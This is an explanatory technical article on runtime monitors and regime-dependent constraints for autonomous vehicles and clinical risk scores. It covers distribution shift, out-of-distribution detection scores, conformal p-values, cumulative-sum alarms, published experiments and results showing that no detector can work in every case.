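# Runtime safety monitors and regime-dependent constraints in autonomous vehicles and clinical decision support

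## Learned controllers, training regimes and runtime monitors

A learned controller is a system whose actions or recommendations come from a model fitted to data. Examples include the network that steers an automated car, an algorithm that sets a drug dose, and a score that ranks hospital patients by risk. Such systems tend to perform well under conditions that resemble their training and validation data (the training regime), and less predictably elsewhere. A runtime monitor is a component that checks the system during use and raises an alarm at signs of trouble. The alarm must then trigger a response, which can be to tighten a limit on what the learned controller may do (a regime-dependent constraint) or to switch to a fallback, which may be a simpler controller, a safe stop, or a person.

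A car that steers by camera may have been trained mostly on images from clear days. When it drives into fog, contrast falls and distant objects disappear from the image, but the network still outputs a steering angle and a speed for every frame. The network's confidence is little help in detecting the problem. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) points out that classification networks are often confidently wrong on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data.

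In hospitals, the same problem develops more slowly and is harder to notice. Sepsis is a runaway immune response to infection that damages organs, and many hospitals use a score that estimates each patient's risk of it from vital signs and laboratory results. The score can become less accurate if the patients change or if it is used at a hospital with different patients. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared three collections of intensive-care records, two American and one Swiss, covering 216,536 stays. Between any two collections, 18 to 29 of the 48 measurements taken over time differed significantly in mean, variance, minimum and maximum. Models trained on one collection and applied unchanged to another reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.69, while models trained on the full local data reached 0.70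 to 0.77. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5.) The commercial Epic sepsis model reached 0.63 in outside testing, which is within the range of the models applied to a new collection.

### The monitoring loop

In an autonomous vehicle, the monitor scores camera frames many times a second. The score might measure how far a frame's contrast and brightness are from those of the training images. If it rises above a threshold, the car slows and leaves a longer gap to the vehicle ahead. If it stays high, the car looks for a place to stop. When the score falls, for example because fog has thinned, the limits on speed and following distance relax.

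*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, lists what designers should specify in advance for each monitored condition: the assumption being monitored, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. For fog, the assumption might be that the camera can make out a pedestrian at the car's stopping distance. Designers should set the deadline as carefully as the threshold, because an alarm that comes too late for any safe response is useless.

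Monitors usually escalate their responses in steps. In *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper from operations research, a hard breach of a threshold tightens the permitted actions, persistent breaches switch the system to a conservative policy, and sustained high risk requires a person's approval before the system commits to any action. In *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026) propose a similar scheme for hospitals that works much more slowly, using batches of recent patients. One of its scores, the Population Stability Index, measures how far a variable's distribution has moved from its baseline. Staff investigate when the index exceeds 0.1 and retrain the model when it exceeds 0.2. Alerts run from yellow (investigate) through orange (recalibrate) to red (go back to the previous version). These thresholds are proposals, and Al-Horani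 and Tadesse tell hospitals to set their own.

A system needs a separate check before it resumes normal operation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a robot that halts while carrying a mug. The robot can safely set the mug down, but before it proposes another movement it must confirm that the area is clear, the load is stable and the task still makes sense. Engineers also commonly set the release threshold below the alarm threshold, so that a car in patchy fog does not speed up and slow down every few seconds. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for driver assistance, defines a separate "passive" mode for a system that is back within its limits and ready to assist but is not yet exerting control.

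### A permitted set that depends on the regime

Let x stand for the measured state of the car or patient, and let r be the monitor's estimate of the regime, with r = 0 for conditions that the training data cover well and larger values for conditions further away. A regime-dependent constraint is then a set U(x, r) of permitted actions. The learned controller proposes an action u. If u lies in U(x, r), the system carries it out; if not, the system substitutes a permitted action, often the nearest one, or goes to its fallback. The set shrinks as conditions move away from the training data:

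U(x, r₂) ⊆ U(x, r₁) whenever r₂ > r₁.

A rough calculation shows how fog shrinks the set of safe speeds. A car travelling at v metres per second that takes half a second to begin braking, and then slows at 5 m/s², needs 0.5v + v²/10 metres to stop. If the car must be able to stop within the distance its camera can resolve, its speed is capped, and the cap falls as fog shortens that distance.

| Distance the camera can resolve | Highest permitted speed |
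|---|---|
| 105 m | 108 km/h |
| 50 m | 72 km/h |
| 30 m | 54 km/h |
| 15 m | 36 km/h |

The learned controller still chooses its steering and speed, but from a smaller set of permitted actions. That set depends on the state x as well as r, because a lorry 20 metres ahead removes options in any weather. European law already allows for such restrictions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines a "control strategy" that may include a temporary cut in maximum speed in bad weather or near the edge of the conditions the vehicle can handle. For a sepsis score, the permitted actions are to show the score and page a nurse, show it with a warning, or show nothing.

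U(x, r) can fail even when the formula is right, because the regime r is only an estimate. If that estimate comes from the same fogged camera that feeds the driving network, one fault can disable both the controller and its monitor. *Physical AI* warns about shared sensing failures of this kind. The set must also always contain at least one safe action. For example, stopping a car in a live motorway lane in fog satisfies a speed cap, but the car may be hit from behind.

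### Three kinds of shift

Data seen in deployment can differ from the training data in several ways, and a monitor that detects one can miss another. The training data come from a joint distribution p(x, y), where x is the input and y is what the model predicts, such as whether a pedestrian is present or whether a patient develops sepsis. This distribution factors as p(y | x)p(x) or as p(x | y)p(y), and each kind of shift changes one factor.

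Covariate shift changes p(x), the mix of inputs, and leaves p(y | x) unchanged. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the standard road example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Another road example is fog heavier than the designers expected. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, a design for a bedside warning system, gives the clinical example of a specialist cardiac centre whose referred patients arrive with higher levels of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, than patients at the general hospital that supplied the training data.

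Prevalence shift, often called label shift, changes p(y) but not p(x | y). Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector moved to a country with more pedestrians. In a hospital, it is a change in how many patients fall ill, which can change the share of alerts that are correct. Suppose a score flags 80% of patients who will develop sepsis and 10% of those who will not. If 10% of patients develop sepsis, 47% of the flags are correct. If only 2% do, that share falls to 14%, even though neither the score nor any individual patient has changed.

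Concept shift changes p(y | x), so the same input now implies a different outcome. Hodge and colleagues give a change in the friction coefficient as an example of a shift in how the world responds to the controller. When a car's tyres are worn, the same speed and braking command produce a longer stop. For risk scores, Al-Horani and Tadesse cite updated treatment guidelines. If doctors start treating a certain pattern of symptoms earlier, fewer patients with that pattern deteriorate, and a model fitted to the old outcomes overstates their risk.

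Concept shift is especially hard for a monitor to detect because p(x) can stay unchanged, in which case a component that watches only the inputs will miss it. Detecting the shift then requires comparing predictions with outcomes. On the road, the outcome of braking is known within a second or two, while on a hospital ward an outcome may take weeks.

Real events rarely involve only one kind of shift. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* notes that data collection, the mix of patients and clinical decisions all changed together during the COVID-19 pandemic. The size of a shift also doesn't show how much harm it does. *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* tested what happens to predictions of risk from blood glucose when every sensor reading rises by 20 mg/dL. The change in the inputs was about 21 standard deviations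 beyond ordinary sampling variation, yet AUROC barely moved because it depends on how the model ranks patients. Sensitivity, the share of true cases caught at a fixed cut-off, fell significantly, which a hospital tracking only AUROC would have missed.

Statistical significance misleads in the other direction, by flagging small differences. In the intensive-care comparison by Tranchellini and colleagues, the two American collections had the most measurements with significant differences (29) and the fewest with medium or large differences (seven). With tens of thousands of patients, almost any difference is significant, so an alarm triggered by a significance test would go off constantly.

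### The operational design domain, and who is driving

Vehicle developers write down the conditions in which an automated vehicle is supposed to function, such as roads, speeds, weather and times of day. These conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD). An ODD can exclude fog, for example.

The ODD is a specification, and it can differ from what a model has learned. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign reader for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in so few training images that the model never learns it. A rule that checks the car's location catches the problem with the Chinese sign but misses the one with the rare European sign. Training data can also fall outside the ODD. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine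 Learning*, checked a public set of 12,212 training images for finding runways from a landing aircraft and found that only about 64% met the ODD they had written for the task.

The right response at the edge of the ODD depends on who is driving. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, distinguishes Level 2 driver assistance from automated driving systems, Levels 3 to 5. Level 2 steers and controls speed, but the driver must stay fully engaged, while an automated driving system is intended to do the whole task within its ODD without the driver's involvement. In an assisted car the fallback is the driver, who is already responsible, and an alarm such as the one from Tesla's visibility monitor prompts them to act. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. A driverless car has nobody to take over, so it must bring itself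 to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash.

UNECE requires driver assistance systems to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel or eyes are on the road. It acknowledges that these checks cannot directly detect a driver who is thinking about something else, which is a known weakness of relying on the driver to supervise.

### Four measures of a monitor

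Four quantities describe a monitor's performance. Missed detections are hazardous situations in which it raises no alarm, and false alarms are safe situations in which it raises one. Detection delay is the time from the onset of the hazard to the alarm, and the time left to act is the time from the alarm to the harm.

Dario and colleagues measured the first two in fog. They trained a runway detector on synthetic clear-weather images, then added artificial fog at three strengths to 2,212 test images. They ran a monitor that rejects any image whose brightness, saturation or other simple properties fall outside the training range. Each figure below is a share of all the images at that fog strength.

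| Fog | Detector wrong | Wrong, and monitor silent | Correct, but monitor rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% |
| Medium | 26.1% | 6.2% | 58.7% |
| Heavy | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% |

In heavy fog the monitor misses almost no errors because it rejects about 95% of all images, including most of those the detector handled correctly. It detects fog but doesn't identify which foggy images the detector will get wrong. Its performance in light fog is arguably worse, since it misses more than half of the errors and still rejects nearly a third of all images for no benefit. The team considers heavy rejection tolerable because such conditions are rare, which is reasonable for an airport with clear skies but much less so for a taxi fleet in a foggy city.

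A test on individual images cannot measure the two quantities that involve time, which trade off against the others. For example, averaging the score over several frames removes some false alarms but lengthens the delay.

The time needed depends on the fallback. For a driver at Level 3, the relevant review is *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). Across the studies it cites, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to resume control, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and slow responders form a long tail. Experimenters recommend giving between 5 and 15 seconds of warning. A longer warning is not always better, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

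In the speed table, a car travelling at 72 km/h with 50 metres of visibility has 2.5 seconds before it reaches an obstacle in the fog, which is less than the average takeover time. The car can brake in time on its own, but a driver who was reading cannot take over that quickly, so the request to take over has to come before the car reaches the fog bank. Drivers supervising a Level 2 system are supposed to be watching the road already, but *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* puts even their response to a complicated situation in the tens of seconds.

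### How vehicles differ from clinical advice

The European Commission describes steering and braking as working over milliseconds, and lane choice and overtaking as working over seconds. Because a car acts on the world directly and at these speeds, its monitor has to evaluate the current input and respond without waiting for anyone. Sinha and colleagues distinguish this real-time scale from two longer ones, the length of a trip or task and the months over which developers collect data and retrain. Clinical monitoring happens mostly on the longest of these scales.

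Advice from a risk score usually passes through a clinician, who can disregard it. A fallback is also always available, since a hospital that switches off its sepsis score still has doctors and nurses looking for sepsis. But clinician review can fail as a safeguard when staff follow alerts without questioning them. Al-Horani and Tadesse list this over-reliance among the failure modes of clinical AI.

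The larger difficulty is measuring a score's current accuracy, which nobody can do until the records show which patients fell ill. A new site may not even know its basic event rate at the start. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* proposes estimating that rate from the first 500 patient-days of live data. Treatment also distorts the records. If a correct alert prompts early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert is recorded as a false alarm, and a model retrained on those data learns to give less warning for similar patients. Braking for a pedestrian poses a similar problem because it prevents the collision, but the car's sensors will have recorded the pedestrian.

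A wrong threshold in a hospital tends to harm every patient a little, so the damage goes unnoticed until someone compiles the outcomes. Automated insulin delivery is the medical case closest to driving, because the software reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the pump itself, without a clinician reviewing the dose first.

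## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

To detect out-of-distribution inputs, a monitor needs a score that is low for inputs resembling the training data and high for others. Most of the many scores researchers have proposed use one of four quantities: the model's confidence, the overall size of its outputs, the input's distance from the training data in the model's internal features, or the error a second network makes when reconstructing the input. Each score covers a single input, but a car or a hospital ward produces a stream of them, so a usable monitor must also turn thousands of scores into a tolerable number of alarms.

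### Scoring a single input

Suppose a network sorts objects in a camera image x into classes such as car, cyclist and pedestrian. Its last layer produces one number per class, the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x), and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)).

The maximum softmax probability, max_k p_k(x), is the largest probability the classifier assigns to any class. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input, on the theory that the probability will spread over several classes when an object fits none of them. The score takes almost no computation. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison in which it did best overall, though no score came first on every dataset and model.

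One weakness is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The logits (10, 4, 3) and (3, −3, −4) both give the top class a probability of 99.7%. The energy score keeps the information about overall size that softmax throws away:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)).

The sum is the denominator of the softmax. The two examples have energies of about −10 and −3, and the higher value marks the second input as less familiar. The reasoning is that an image with many of the features typical of a class tends to produce a large logit, while an image with few of them produces small logits, even if one is clearly larger than the others.

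Mahalanobis distance uses an earlier layer, where the network has condensed the image into a list of features e(x). From the training data, engineers compute the average feature list μ_c for each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

D(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

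The matrix Σ⁻¹ puts the distance in units of normal variation. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 5 in a feature with a standard deviation of 1 adds 25 to the score. The same deviation in a feature with a standard deviation of 10 adds only 0.25.

Reconstruction error requires a second network, an autoencoder, which learns to compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. If x is the original image and x̂ is the rebuilt one, the score is R(x) = ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. An autoencoder trained on dry streets tends to rebuild dry streets well and rain on the road badly. This score also works for controllers that output a steering angle or a distance, which have no classes and therefore no softmax.

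Hodge and colleagues distinguish filters, which are detectors built into the monitored model, from wrappers, which are separate algorithms that run around it. Filters are efficient, but their quality depends on the model they are supposed to check. Bad training data can also degrade both the model and its filter. In a test of 20 detectors that the review describes, mislabelled training examples made detection worse overall, by amounts that were hard to predict.

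### From a score to a p-value

A raw score has no natural threshold, since nobody can tell from the number alone whether a reconstruction error of 412 is high. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out data to control error rates, offers a way to find out. Developers set aside n examples from the training regime that they did not use to fit the detector (the calibration set) and compute their scores α₁, …, α_n. A new input with score α then gets the p-value

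p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ α) / (n + 1).

With 2,040 calibration images, of which 20 score at least as high as the new one, p is 21/2,041, or about 0.01.

If the new input and the calibration examples are exchangeable, the method guarantees that the chance of p being at or below a threshold ε is at most ε. Exchangeable means that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to take any rank among all the scores. The guarantee holds for any score and any distribution of data.

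The guarantee covers only false alarms. Random scores would satisfy it without distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. How many unfamiliar inputs get a small p-value depends on how good the score is, and calibration on familiar data cannot measure that.

The size of the calibration set also limits how strict a threshold can be. With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a monitor with a threshold of 0.1% needs at least 999 examples before it can raise an alarm.

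### False alarms per hour

A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame gives 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. A car that braked at each one would be unusable and probably dangerous to the traffic behind it.

Reducing false alarms to one in 1,000 hours would require a rate of one in 36 million frames. A conformal threshold that strict needs about 36 million calibration frames, or 1,000 hours of driving.

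Hospital systems process fewer inputs. A sepsis model that updates its score every hour for 500 patients processes 12,000 inputs a day, so the same 0.1% rate gives 12 false alarms. Staff could probably tolerate that if each one took a minute to dismiss, though they already receive many other alerts.

Hodge and colleagues advise developers to specify a detector's false-positive rate at a stated detection rate, so that they have a testable target. For a vehicle, it makes sense to state that target per hour as well, because a per-frame percentage doesn't show how often passengers will experience false alarms.

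Waiting for several unusual frames in a row can reduce false alarms, but by less than it would if frames were independent, because frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene. A strange billboard that produces a high score in one frame will usually produce a high score in the next ten. With independent frames, two consecutive false alarms at 0.1% each would have a probability of one in a million, and the car would have one about every 28 hours, but the true rate is much higher.

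### Accumulating evidence over a stream

A more careful way to combine p-values is to treat each one as a round in a fair betting game. The stake starts at 1, and each p-value multiplies it by εp^(ε−1), where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. On familiar data, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the multiplier averages 1, so the expected stake stays at 1. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

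Ten p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the stake to almost 10 million, while ten of 0.5 shrink it to 1/32. If the p-values really are independent and evenly spread, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the stream runs. To avoid having to pick ε, engineers can average over all its values:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ᵢ εpᵢ^(ε−1) dε.

Video frames are correlated, which violates the independence assumption. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that this makes the martingale grow continuously even during ordinary driving. They tried two ways to address this.

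The first method uses a variational autoencoder, which can produce many slightly different reconstructions of one image. Each reconstruction gives a p-value, and M combines these p-values, so every frame has its own M. The second method uses a deep SVDD (support vector data description), a network that learns to map familiar images close to a central point. An image's score is its distance from that point, and M combines the p-values of the last N frames.

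Neither method fully restores the guarantee. The 2020 paper treats the p-values from one frame as independent and uniformly distributed. A longer version, *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022), corrects this, because all the reconstructions come from the same image. The sliding window has a similar problem with neighbouring frames. In practice, M is a useful measure of strangeness, but its threshold has to be set by testing.

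A cumulative-sum detector then checks whether M stays high. It starts at S(0) = 0 and updates at every frame:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + M(t−1) − δ).

The allowance δ is slightly more than M usually contributes on familiar data. Familiar frames therefore lower S towards zero, and a run of unfamiliar frames raises it. When S passes a threshold τ, the monitor raises an alarm and resets S to zero. Because S cannot fall below zero, an hour of uneventful driving does not delay the next alarm. M can vary by many orders of magnitude, so Cai and Koutsoukos use its logarithm in the sum.

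The delay is roughly τ / (log M − δ). The table gives this delay for a camera running at 20 frames a second with δ = 6, leaving out the one-frame lag in the formula.

| Average log M in the new conditions | Delay with τ = 78 | Delay with τ = 156 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.4 s | 0.8 s |
| 9 | 1.4 s | 2.7 s |
| 7 | 4.0 s | 7.9 s |

The lower threshold halves the delay but causes more false alarms. For example, if an odd road sign raises log M to 20 for eight frames, S rises by 112, which triggers an alarm at τ = 78 but not at τ = 156. Both thresholds can miss mild changes. If log M settles at 5 in light drizzle, S doesn't accumulate, so there is no alarm however long the drizzle lasts.

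The same arithmetic applies to clinical monitoring, but inputs arrive much more slowly. A detector that needs 20 strange inputs can get them in two seconds from a camera running at 10 frames per second, but takes four days on a ward that admits five patients a day. The martingale's guarantee is more believable in hospitals, however, because separate patients are much closer to independent than neighbouring video frames are.

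### The Vanderbilt experiments

Cai and Koutsoukos tested these detectors on emergency braking in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The simulated car approached a stopped car from about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 km/h. A network estimated the distance from camera images 20 times a second. A separate controller, trained by trial and error, set the braking force, with the goal of stopping 1 to 3 metres short.

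The distance network was trained on 8,160 images with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 out of 100, and its average error on test images was 0.56 metres. The detectors were trained on the same images and calibrated on another 2,040. The rain affected only the images, so the car's grip on the road stayed the same.

In one run, the rain setting rose above 20 after two seconds. The error in the estimated distance grew to almost 9 metres, and the car hit the car ahead.

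The researchers simulated 200 runs. In 92 of them the rain gradually rose past 20, and in the other 108 it stayed within the training range. They also tried each detector with a saliency map, which gives more weight to the parts of the image that most influence the network's output. The ranges below cover the parameter settings they tried.

| Detector | False alarms in 108 runs | Missed in 92 runs | Average delay |
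|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0–2 | 0–1 | 0.9–1.0 s |
| Autoencoder with saliency map | 0–1 | 0–2 | 1.1–1.2 s |
| SVDD | 0–2 | 0–1 | 0.6–0.9 s |
| SVDD with saliency map | 0–2 | 0–1 | 0.7–1.0 s |

Detection with the autoencoder relied heavily on the cumulative sum. The values of M for familiar and rainy frames overlapped by about 32%, so a threshold on M alone would have produced many errors. The saliency maps delayed alarms slightly, which Cai and Koutsoukos consider reasonable because the distance estimates were still accurate when the rain had only just passed 20.

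These are good results, but the evidence for them is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers searched for values of δ and τ that gave few false alarms and delays under 25 frames, apparently using the same 200 runs they reported. The 108 runs of ordinary driving, at about seven seconds each, total less than 13 minutes. Even zero false alarms in 13 minutes would be statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 an hour.

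The simulation also stopped as soon as an alarm went off, so the test did not measure whether the car could have avoided the crash. At 97 km/h, a car travels 27 metres during a one-second delay.

The second experiment used a network trained on 14 hours of human driving to steer, accelerate and brake directly from camera images. Black lines painted on a simulated road can make this network follow a path the attacker chooses. The detectors flagged all 105 painted-line attacks, including the 36 that did not make the car crash. Unfamiliar inputs are often harmless, and a detector of unfamiliarity cannot distinguish them from harmful ones.

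The painted-line test had only 127 calibration images. Cai and Koutsoukos leave out the "+1" terms in the p-value formula, so any frame that scores above all 127 gets a p-value of zero, although 127 images are too few to justify a p-value below 1/128. They also don't report how many false alarms occurred on unpainted roads. The attackers had not designed the lines to evade a detector, and Cai and Koutsoukos leave attacks of that kind to future work.

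A third test used real camera data from Ford, recorded at seven frames a second. A network learned to predict changes in a car's heading using footage from one drive in cloudy weather on freeways, overpasses and bridges. The unfamiliar data came from a sunny drive through residential streets. The detectors raised no false alarms in 50 familiar clips, missed at most one of 50 unfamiliar ones, and took between 1.4 and 2.3 seconds on average to raise an alarm. This shift was easy to detect because both the weather and the type of road changed.

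A monitor must also finish before the next frame arrives, and the braking system takes a new image every 50 milliseconds. The SVDD detector took about 2.4 milliseconds per frame. The autoencoder took about 31 milliseconds with 10 reconstructions and about 65 with 20, which is too slow. A simpler score that compared each image with its nearest neighbours in the training set took about two seconds.

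### New objects and newer tests

Heavy rain is relatively easy to detect because it changes the whole image, but a new kind of object is harder to detect because it may occupy only a few hundred pixels. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a set of slides by Koutsoukos, describes a test on airport images from Boeing. A detector combining an autoencoder with an SVDD was trained on 23,403 images of aircraft and ground vehicles, then had to flag images that contained people. It reached an AUROC of about 0.85, which means that when an image with people was paired with one without, it ranked the two in the wrong order about 15% of the time. This result is sobering because a person near a moving aircraft is the sort of surprise that a monitor should catch.

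More recent work examines whether a score also tracks the model's errors. *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen and Wang, 2025), a master's thesis with Volvo, measured the straight-line distance between a new image's features in an object detector's hidden layers and those of the training images. Across simulated street scenes, detection tended to get worse as the distance grew, and the method picked out irrelevant images such as pictures of animals. The thesis includes no tests on real roads, and the animal pictures are very different from anything a car's camera would plausibly capture.

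In the runway tests by Dario and colleagues, however, the monitor missed most of the detector's errors in light fog. Together, the experiments suggest that current scores detect large changes well but small ones poorly, which is a problem if a model starts to fail before its inputs look very strange.

### Proofs that no detector works everywhere

Better scores may close some of this gap but cannot close all of it, as Fang, Li and colleagues showed in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022).

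In their setting, developers have training data from a familiar distribution D_in. In use, a fraction α of inputs comes from another distribution, D_out, which the developers have never seen. Leaving aside mistakes in sorting familiar inputs into classes, a detector makes two kinds of error. It flags familiar inputs at a rate R_in and misses unfamiliar ones at a rate R_out, for a total error of

R = (1 − α)R_in + αR_out.

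Detection is learnable if some training method, given only samples from D_in, approaches the lowest achievable R as the number of samples grows. The same method must do this for every pair of distributions that might occur.

When the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, a monitor cannot learn the best detection rule from training data alone. That rule flags an input x whenever αf_out(x) > (1 − α)f_in(x), where f_in and f_out are the densities of x under the familiar and unfamiliar distributions, and α is the weight given to unfamiliar inputs. The training data provide information about f_in but not f_out.

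Suppose 2% of training images show light mist, and one input in ten will come from new conditions. If the new conditions are fog banks, where half the images show light mist, then 5% of all inputs will be misty images from new conditions and 1.8% will be misty images from familiar ones, so the detector should flag mist. If the new conditions are tunnels, where there is no mist, every misty image will come from familiar conditions, so the detector should not flag mist. The training data are identical in both cases, so no training method can make the right choice in both.

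One might hope that the trouble goes away when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that it often remains. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and an input that falls in a gap could belong to either side. For detectors built from standard fully connected networks, they show that detection is learnable in this case only if the number of possible inputs is finite. (Digital images are finite in number, but there are so many of them that this is no comfort.)

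*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, extends the impossibility results to AUROC. Because AUROC does not depend on where developers set the threshold, choosing a better threshold does not avoid these results.

The proofs concern the worst case, and extra assumptions can make detection possible. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough, even under a looser definition of learnability that lets the amount of training data needed depend on the particular distributions. Detection does become learnable under this definition if every unfamiliar input lies more than some fixed distance τ from all familiar ones.

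If every unfamiliar input lies more than τ from every familiar one, a simple detector works. It accepts any input within τ of a training example and flags everything else. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and it raises fewer false alarms as the training examples cover more of the familiar region.

Whether a gap exists depends on the kind of change. Changes in weather usually leave no gap, because drizzle turns into heavy rain gradually. Cai and Koutsoukos raised the rain setting gradually in the braking experiment, and they attribute the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar scores to this. A temperature sensor that suddenly switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves a gap, and a range check is enough to detect it.

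### Whether the scores measure the right thing

The learnability proofs would apply even to an ideal detector. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that popular detectors have a more basic flaw. A detector should estimate whether an input came from a different distribution. Softmax and energy scores instead measure whether a classifier is unsure which of its known labels to assign, and Mahalanobis distance measures whether an input's features are unusual. An input can easily have an uncertain label or unusual features without coming from a different distribution, and vice versa.

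A classifier learns only what helps it separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained one on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on images of dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so the two produced nearly the same features. Mahalanobis distance therefore separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

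To test whether a better distance measure could help, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar images in advance. Even this classifier made errors on difficult datasets, and the researchers treat its error as the minimum for any method that uses those features. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance had additional error. Keeping only the most informative directions in the features improved its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for others.

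Confidence scores made many ordinary photographs look unfamiliar because they contained several objects and the classifiers were rightly unsure how to label them. The classifiers also labelled many unfamiliar images with confidence. Across 14 image classifiers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the confidence-based scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. On a camera recording 10 frames per second, that threshold would give 1,800 false alarms an hour.

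Li and colleagues then go through the usual remedies:

- Larger models help slowly. The largest that they tested, pre-trained on internet-scale data, still had an error floor above 5% on a difficult dataset.
- Training a model to be unsure about a set of odd examples improved detection on most benchmarks, but lowered its accuracy on noisy or altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.
- Combining several models, or otherwise estimating uncertainty about a model's parameters, works less well as training data grow, because that uncertainty shrinks even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. Hodge and colleagues separately judge the common approximations inadequate for most safety-critical systems at run time.
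- Models of the input distribution itself also disappoint. A high probability under the training distribution does not show that an input is improbable under some other one, and in one experiment the detector improved as its model of the familiar data got worse.

The first part of this critique does not apply to reconstruction error, which does not come from a classifier. But reconstruction error also measures something slightly different from unfamiliarity. In the braking experiment, the autoencoder's p-values dropped when an ordinary speed-limit sign came into view, because the network could not reconstruct the sign accurately.

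Making a model robust also conflicts with using it as its own monitor. Developers want a driving network whose outputs stay the same in rain. The better they succeed, the less information its outputs and features contain about rain. This is harmless as long as the network drives well in the wet, but it means that a confidence score is based on little information about the rain when the rain gets heavier than the network can handle.

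The critique's experiments are limited to image classifiers and some language data, with no driving or patient data, and many involve new classes of object. It also barely covers systems that pool evidence over time. But pooling alone does not solve the problem, because averaging a score over 20 frames does not help if the score cannot detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Detectors for shifts that developers can name

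An engineer rarely needs to detect every kind of unfamiliar input. Fang and colleagues recommend different algorithms for different settings rather than one universal algorithm. Before a car leaves the factory, its developers can list conditions such as heavy rain, fog, darkness, low sun and a dirty lens. For each condition, they can collect or simulate examples, choose a score that responds to it, and measure how often the monitor misses it.

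An experiment by Li and colleagues supports this approach, although they used it for a different purpose. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" that they filled with cups and skyscrapers. The extra class worked well for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This suggests that a detector can learn to flag the kinds of input its developers thought to include.

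Li and colleagues consider this unrealistic for many applications, such as autonomous driving, where they rightly point out that each surprise on the road is different. However, fog is a common hazard, and a monitor that reliably detects it is useful even if it cannot recognise a mattress falling off a lorry. The Vanderbilt braking test is best read as evidence for a rain detector whose developers had examples of rain to tune it on.

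With this defence, a developer can claim only that the monitor detects a specific list of conditions, at stated rates and with a stated number of false alarms an hour. That is a weaker claim than detecting unfamiliar inputs in general, but an outsider can check it. Simpler tools may handle some of the listed conditions. A rain sensor may detect rain better than an autoencoder does, and basic checks of image quality may catch a blurred scan without any model of the training distribution. A learned detector is justified only for conditions that no cheap sensor or simple rule can catch.

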